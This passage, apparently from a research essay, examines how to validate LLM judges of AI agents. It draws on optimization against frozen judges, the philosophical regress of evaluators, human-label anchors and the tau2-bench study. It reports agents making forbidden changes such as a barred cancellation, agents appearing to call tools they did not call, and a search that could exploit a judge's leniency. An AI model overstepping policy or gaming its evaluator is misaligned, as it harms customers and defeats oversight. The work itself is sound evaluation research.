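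Updates without labels can also make the grader worse. DUET normally returns most often to tasks whose scores have recently changed. When it went through the finance tasks in a fixed order instead, the grader's success rate fell from 67.9% before training to 62.7%. The agent still reached 95.9%, so a team that watched only the agent would not have noticed the grader's decline. Editing both prompts in every round also gave worse results than alternating between them, perhaps because it made it harder to tell which edit had helped.

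JET avoids this risk by finishing the judge before the agent starts to change. The judge is a program that extracts evidence from a record of the agent's actions, asks a language model to assess that evidence and adjusts the score. Teng and colleagues improved the judge on 500 records of an agent shopping for clothes in a simulated store, all with known rewards. They then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of edits to a shopping agent that had to buy other goods, such as garden products and electronics. The true rewards for these tasks stayed hidden until the end.

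On new tasks, agents that started from a basic program earned an average reward of 0.79 out of 1 with the evolved judge and 0.70 with a fixed rubric. They bought exactly the right product 50.6% of the time with the evolved judge and 37.2% with the fixed rubric. The gain was much smaller (0.695 against 0.670) when the agents started from a program already optimized for clothes.

In one example, an agent bought a rug of the right kind, color and price but the wrong size, which earned a true reward of 0.83. The fixed rubric gave it 0.32 and also marked the price as a problem. The evolved judge gave it 0.83 and identified the size as the only problem. Such feedback probably explains most of the gain. Always choosing the best program from each fixed-rubric run would have closed only about a tenth of the gap, so the evolved judge mainly helped the search produce better programs.

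The frozen judge was still fairly accurate after 40 rounds of optimization against it. In the runs that started from a basic program, it gave the final agents an average of 0.75, slightly below their true reward of 0.78 on the same tasks. When the model that proposed the edits also scored them, it gave its chosen programs 0.78, but their true reward was only 0.61. The difference may be partly because the evolved judge relied heavily on deterministic checks. It predicted rewards at least as accurately with its language model switched off.

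A longer search might still find a weakness in the evolved judge, which scored complete failures too high. Their true reward was zero, but the judge gave them an average of 0.30 to 0.40, compared with about 0.15 from the fixed rubric. These runs had only 15 to 22 such failures in every 500 tasks, but an optimizer could learn to produce more of them if they were easier than partial successes.

The size of JET's advantage is also uncertain. In a second series of five runs with the same tasks and search procedure, agents guided by an evolved judge averaged 0.69 on new tasks, less than the fixed rubric achieved in the first series. The second series did not include the fixed rubric, so it is unclear whether the advantage disappeared or all the scores were lower. JET depends on the scoring rule staying the same. A judge trained on clothes can assess the purchase of a rug because both tasks reward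 a match with the customer's request. If the store began to reward something else, such as fewer returns, the frozen judge would keep guiding agents toward the old goal.

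## Who evaluates the evaluator

The Red Queen system promoted the evaluators that best matched a set of human decisions, which helps only if those decisions were good. The same doubt applies to any check on a judge, and it leads to an argument with no obvious end:

1. A verdict deserves trust only if someone has checked the judge that gave it.
2. The result of that check is itself a verdict, this time about the judge.
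3. The check therefore deserves trust only if someone has checked whoever made it, and so on.

### An endless chain, a circle or a stopping point

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem for beliefs. As Klein explains in *Infinitism*, anyone can ask for the reason behind a belief, and then for the reason behind that reason. The chain of reasons can go on forever, return to an earlier reason, or stop at a reason with nothing behind it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, infinitists accept a chain that never ends, some coherentists accept one that repeats, and foundationalists accept one that stops.

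With AI judges, an endless chain would mean always adding another judge to check the last one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments* mentions the objection to infinitism that finite minds could not justify anything this way. A team with a limited budget would have to stop even sooner. *Epistemic infinitism* (Aikin, 2018) also asks whether the view is really a form of scepticism. The same worry applies to judges, because if each one gets its credibility only from the next, adding more judges never supplies any.

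In a circular arrangement, the judges check each other. Coherentists hold that reasons can support one another as a group, and agreement among judges can look convincing in the same way. Mutual checking can reveal errors, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on the same item, at least one must be wrong. But agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

The remaining option is to stop the regress. *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) describes foundationalism as the view that all knowledge rests "ultimately on a foundation" of beliefs not inferred from others. For judges, the foundation would be an anchor, such as a payment record that shows whether a refund went through. Critics object that any stopping point is arbitrary, but even a fallible anchor is useful if it fails for different reasons than the judge does and if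 people can find out how often it fails.

### When guardians can watch each other

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defended a version of the circle in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that husbands could trust the guards they hired to watch their wives. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems to require infinitely many guards.

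Hurwicz answers with a circle of three guards. The first protects a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This works only if being watched makes a guard behave honestly. Elections can have that effect. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors ignore it, voters can remove the supervisors, who therefore have a reason to control the police.

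In another of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. More levels of supervision only meant more people taking a cut. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which also helped their careers.

These examples are about motives. Hurwicz's guards can recognize a theft but need a reason to act on it. A judge that approves a forbidden refund may have failed to recognize that it was forbidden, and no incentive will fix that. A circle of judges therefore works only to the extent that each can detect the others' mistakes.

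*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that LLM judges often can't catch the errors of a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge. The researchers gave three LLM judges 84 items that a decision model had confidently gotten wrong, and the judges repeated 80, 81 and 81 of the errors. On another decision model's 84 errors, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of these items may have had doubtful labels, because the human raters disagreed. But that explanation doesn't fit a separate sample of medical items, where the physicians had been unanimous about 11 of the 12 errors.

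Two of Hurwicz's solutions carry over better. Voters feel the effects of bad policing directly, so they have evidence that doesn't come from the supervisors. A sting operation is a test whose correct result is known in advance, much like MagicSchool's test of its judges on severe failures it had written.

### A chain of judges

Suppose each judge in a chain gives yes-or-no verdicts that match the next judge's 90% of the time, and the last judge matches the truth 90% of the time. Suppose also that mismatches are independent and equally likely in both directions. The first judge is then right whenever the number of mismatches along the chain is even, because two mismatches cancel out. With k links, counting the one between the last judge and the truth, the first judge's accuracy is

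(1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2.

| Links between the first judge and the truth | First judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 55% |

A very long chain provides almost no information about the first judge, whose accuracy approaches that of a coin toss. Without the assumption of independence, the agreement figures are even less informative, since they are compatible with any accuracy from 70% to 100% for three links and from 50% to 100% for five. Judges that share all their errors agree perfectly with each other, but none is more accurate than the last one.

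*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other judges, also concludes that stacking layers of judges has limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check for internal consistency. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) warns that using models to judge other models' evaluations can add uncertainty unless someone validates the results against human judgment or the task itself.

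Research on automated judges can also rely on models for evaluation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, for instance, a model supplied most of the reference scores for code. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint identified the right passage, and no person audited the scoring. To compensate, the paper paired every claim that depended on this model with a result that didn't.

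A team that knows how often the last judge in a chain is right must have compared some verdicts with the truth. It could have made that comparison for the first judge and skipped the rest of the chain. If people label 400 of the first judge's verdicts and find 90% of them correct, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/400) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points. In practice, the regress therefore ends with evidence of a different kind, not with a better judge.

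### What can serve as an anchor

| Anchor | What it can settle | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed tests and recorded state | Whether code works on the tested inputs, or whether a refund happened | Writing the tests, or specifying the correct final state for each task | Tests miss cases, and a correct final state can hide a bad process |
| Human labels | Whether work meets a standard that people recognize but can't write as code | Minutes or hours of a qualified person's time per item | People disagree, get tired or can't see the relevant evidence |
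| Later real-world outcomes | Whether the work had the intended effect | Waiting, and tracing the effect back to an action | The answer comes late, and other causes can affect it |
| Deterministic rules | Whether a specific written condition holds | Writing and maintaining the rule, then almost nothing per check | The rule misses whatever its author didn't anticipate |

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's assessment of itself. They find that systems have improved themselves most where the evaluators were strongest. But the strongest evaluators tend to cover the least. For example, a payment record can show whether a customer got a refund, but not whether the agent was right to offer it.

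A larger sample doesn't correct for errors in human labels. If the labels are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent of the judge's, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% will match only 86% of them (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Adding more labels makes the 86% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 90%. A fault in how a team stores its labels, like the one that mislabeled contracts in Wahi's study, can do more damage than independent errors because it repeats the same mistake.

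Later outcomes can reveal problems that neither the judge nor the reviewers noticed, as when Datadog traced incidents back to code that had passed review. They may eventually show that a gate approved a harmful command, but they can't show on their own that it blocked a harmless one, because the blocked command never runs.

Deterministic rules are attractive mainly because they don't change by themselves. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), an evaluation of models' cancer-treatment decisions, used a scorer that gives identical verdicts whenever it is rerun on the same outputs. That rules out judge drift and makes results from different years comparable. But results can still vary if the evidence does. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for websites, applies fixed rules to what a browser records. It ran 15 model-task combinations three times each.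 The pass-or-fail verdicts never changed, but the finer score had an average standard deviation of 0.093, almost twice the target of 0.05, because pages and fonts load at slightly different times and the rules therefore received different input.

*ProductWebBench* also compared its rules with an LLM judge that had the same evidence. They agreed on 97.7% of 555 results. In all 13 disagreements, the rules failed a result that the judge would have passed. The paper presents this as reassuring because the judge never failed a result that the rules had passed. It is less reassuring for a team thinking of using the judge alone, because the rules passed only 34 results, so 13 of the judge's 47 approvals (28%) were results that the rules had failed.

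Teams can also use rules to choose which verdicts to review. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, fixed rules select suspicious positive scores, and a second model checks them against the record of what the agent did. This review canceled 143 positive scores, many of them given to agents that were stuck in a loop or had only appeared to call a tool. The second model's verdicts still need separate validation, because the rules only determine which scores it reviews.

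### A judge and a simple check on the same episodes

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several evaluators on 2,160 customer-service conversations from the benchmark tau2-bench. The agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, could change airline bookings and retail orders. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Four evaluators scored every conversation:

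- **The benchmark's own scoring** compares the final database with the correct one.
- **An LLM judge**, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the agent's tool calls.
- **The same judge with the policy** also receives the company's rules.
- **A boundary check**, which uses no model, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one happened.

In the cancellation example, the LLM judge passed the agent, while the benchmark's scoring and the boundary check failed it.

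The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. The 98.2% is less impressive given that the judge approved about 96% of all conversations. A judge that approved 96% at random would repeat its verdict about 92% of the time. A judge that approved every conversation would agree with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, nearly as often as the real judge did.

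Two people then labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The LLM judge passed all 11 when it received a shortened transcript and 10 when it received the full one. The table shows how the evaluators did on the labeled conversations, with full transcripts for the judges. A "wrong decision" includes forbidden changes, missing changes, and changes with the wrong content or timing.

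| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The boundary check's perfect result on forbidden changes follows from how Im defined them. A conversation counted only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is what the check detects. The judges' misses are more informative. The check did worse in the next column, where it missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those, a change was due and the agent made one, but it was the wrong change or came at the wrong time.

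GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, caught far more errors than the smaller judge. Adding the policy to its input made it stricter but no better at telling good work from bad. It then caught every forbidden change, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right.

The boundary check relies on information about whether each task calls for a change, which the benchmark provides. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for some requests, but not for a cancellation that depends on the fare and the timing. For those, the company would have to turn the conditions into code, which is much more work than giving one yes-or-no answer per request type.

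Checks also need the right evidence. Im tested a gate in which another model verified each change before it happened. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations without gates, and none of the gates reduced this significantly. In two conversations that Im traced, the verifier rejected legitimate requests because it had received a shortened record. In one, the software kept only the first 800 characters of each message, which cut off the order's status at character 950.

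### How many labels a judge can save

Even an imperfect judge might reduce the number of human labels a team needs. The team could have the judge score thousands of outputs, label a few of them by hand, and use those labels to correct the judge's average. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many human labels this can save.

Let s be 1 if an output is truly good and 0 if it isn't, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same output. With n labeled outputs and many more that only the judge has scored, the basic corrected estimate is

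average of s̃ on the unlabeled outputs + average of (s − s̃) on the labeled ones.

The second term removes the judge's bias. An improved version blends this estimate with the plain average of the labels, in whatever proportion gives the smallest error. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method using only these scores can do better. Compared with using the labels alone, it is worth at most

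τ = 1/(1 − ρ²)

times as many labels, where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so τ is at most 2. However many verdicts the judge gives, it can't save more than half the labels.

If a model succeeds 90% of the time and the judge is right 90% of the time, the judge errs as often as the model fails. Measuring the judge's errors then takes roughly as many labels as counting the model's failures directly. The exact number of labels saved depends on which errors the judge makes, as this table shows for the same two 90% figures.

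| Judge's errors | ρ² | Labels needed to match 400 labels without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure but rejects one in nine good outputs | 0.44 | 222 |
| Wrong on 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones | 0.39 | 244 |
| Approves everything | No correlation | 400 |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, but the last one saves nothing. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is useful for this purpose.

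An uncorrected judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those questions right plus another 5% of the set, and model B gets them right plus another 10%. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, model A scores 95% and model B scores 90%, because every question a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions if both models are right wherever the judge is.

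In their experiments, the savings were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts from leading models of the time were worth more than doubling the number of labels only when the model under test was much weaker, as with Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express its confidence helped a little. The limit is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, its verdicts can be worth up to four times as many labels. The theorem is therefore less restrictive for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. It also assumes that the team chooses outputs to label at random, but more careful sampling rarely got past a factor of two in their tests.

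A judge's bias can differ greatly between the models it evaluates, so a correction measured on last month's agent may be wrong for this month's.

### Meta-evaluation without ground truth

Some researchers think an automated evaluator can be assessed without an anchor for each item. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) presents EvalAgent, which reads an agent's code and activity records and writes a program to evaluate that agent. Nobody has an answer key for these programs, and experts need a long time to read one, so the researchers ask which of two programs is more useful under the same conditions. They argue that such comparisons are more reliable than absolute scores.

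A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, makes the comparisons. It opens the files, checks the plan against the code and picks a winner on each of five criteria, such as whether the metrics are relevant. The tests use AgentEvalBench, which has 20 agents with five test scenarios each.

This approach can find faults that a simple rule would miss. One rival program for evaluating a travel agent counted words from a list of 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. EvalAgent was less likely to write such programs and usually had an LLM judge assess the meaning instead.

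Zhou and colleagues still used people to check the comparing agent. Three experts judged 40 pairs of programs on the five criteria. The agent picked the same overall winner as the experts' majority in 39 of the 40 pairs, and it matched 150 of 200 judgments (75%) on the individual criteria. The experts preferred EvalAgent 79.5% of the time, with 10.5% ties. If those percentages refer to the 200 individual judgments, which they fit, a rule that always picked EvalAgent would have matched the experts more often than the agent did. The agent's rank correlation with the experts was 0.62, so it did follow them to some extent. But because EvalAgent won most of the comparisons, agreeing on 39 of 40 winners is weak evidence that the agent can recognize a bad evaluation.

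Consistency tests can't fill that gap. Two Claude models agreed on 86.6% of comparisons, and three runs of the same model all agreed on 76.3%, but a judge can be consistent and still wrong, as in the tau2-bench study.

The most convincing result comes from running EvalAgent's programs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they worked and gave meaningful results on the first attempt 65% of the time, compared with 30% for a similar system without EvalAgent's written guidance on evaluation. A program failed this test if, for example, it treated the agent's own answers as the correct ones, which is the simplest form of the circularity in the regress argument. Meta-evaluation by agents is a reasonable way to choose between drafts when expert time is short, but here the evidence that it works came from experts and from running the code.

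### When to renew the anchors

A set of labels is evidence about a particular judge, agent and set of tasks, so a team needs new evidence when any of them changes. Old items can still reveal judge drift, but not new ways the agent exploits the judge. They also become less reliable if a team keeps using them to choose between evaluators. Even the Red Queen system's 2η bound covers only accuracy on the anchor.

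Recorded state is the easiest kind of evidence to renew. Im recommends running new conversations with every build, repeating the boundary check automatically, and having people read only the cases where the result has changed. This saves a lot of reading, but it would miss an error that both versions make, so people should also read a random sample.

Human labels take more time. At five minutes each, 400 labels take about 33 hours. Comparing two versions requires even more labels, because both measurements have a margin of error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the judge's accuracy from 90% to 85%, a team needs nearly 700 labels for each version. A team that ships every week probably can't collect that many each time, but 100 labels per version would still measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 6 points, which is enough to notice a large drop. The team could save larger samples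 for new models and major changes to the judge. People who label hundreds of items in a row may also become careless, as users did with approval prompts, so several short sessions are better than one long one.

Sometimes the experts who evaluated earlier models are no longer available to evaluate new ones. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess how well models handle business decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes less practical as access to those experts is lost, and that a different group would produce different numbers. A team can prepare for this by having new experts label some of the old items before the original experts leave. Comparing the two groups' labels shows how much stricter or more lenient the new group is.

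### Who decides what counts as quality

In Im's study, the two annotators read the same policy and judged whether the agent had followed it in each conversation. At first they agreed on only 65% of conversations. They then met and adopted a narrower definition, which counted a conversation as compliant if its final result complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, but given how often each annotator answered "compliant", they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. None of the four main evaluators did better on this question than a rule that always answers "compliant".

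The choice of definition affects how good the agents look. Im cites a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who also counted violations that left the final database correct. These made up 8–17% of the agents' changes. Both definitions are reasonable, and collecting more labels can't settle which one an airline should use.

What counts as quality can also depend on how the criteria are weighted. Zhou and colleagues gave metric relevance a weight of 30%, code quality 25%, and the other three criteria 15% each, and say they set these weights by judgment. A program that wins on the first two criteria and loses on the rest beats its rival 55 to 45, but would lose 60 to 40 if all five were weighted equally.

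Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem that comes before verification, and their hierarchy of evaluators doesn't address it. Similarly, Hurwicz counts a law as successfully implemented when it produces the results it was meant to produce. An airline, for example, writes its agent's policy and so decides which cancellations are forbidden. Passengers might prefer a different rule, but an evaluator that enforces the policy perfectly will never record their objection. They need another way to object, such as complaints that reach the people who write the policy.
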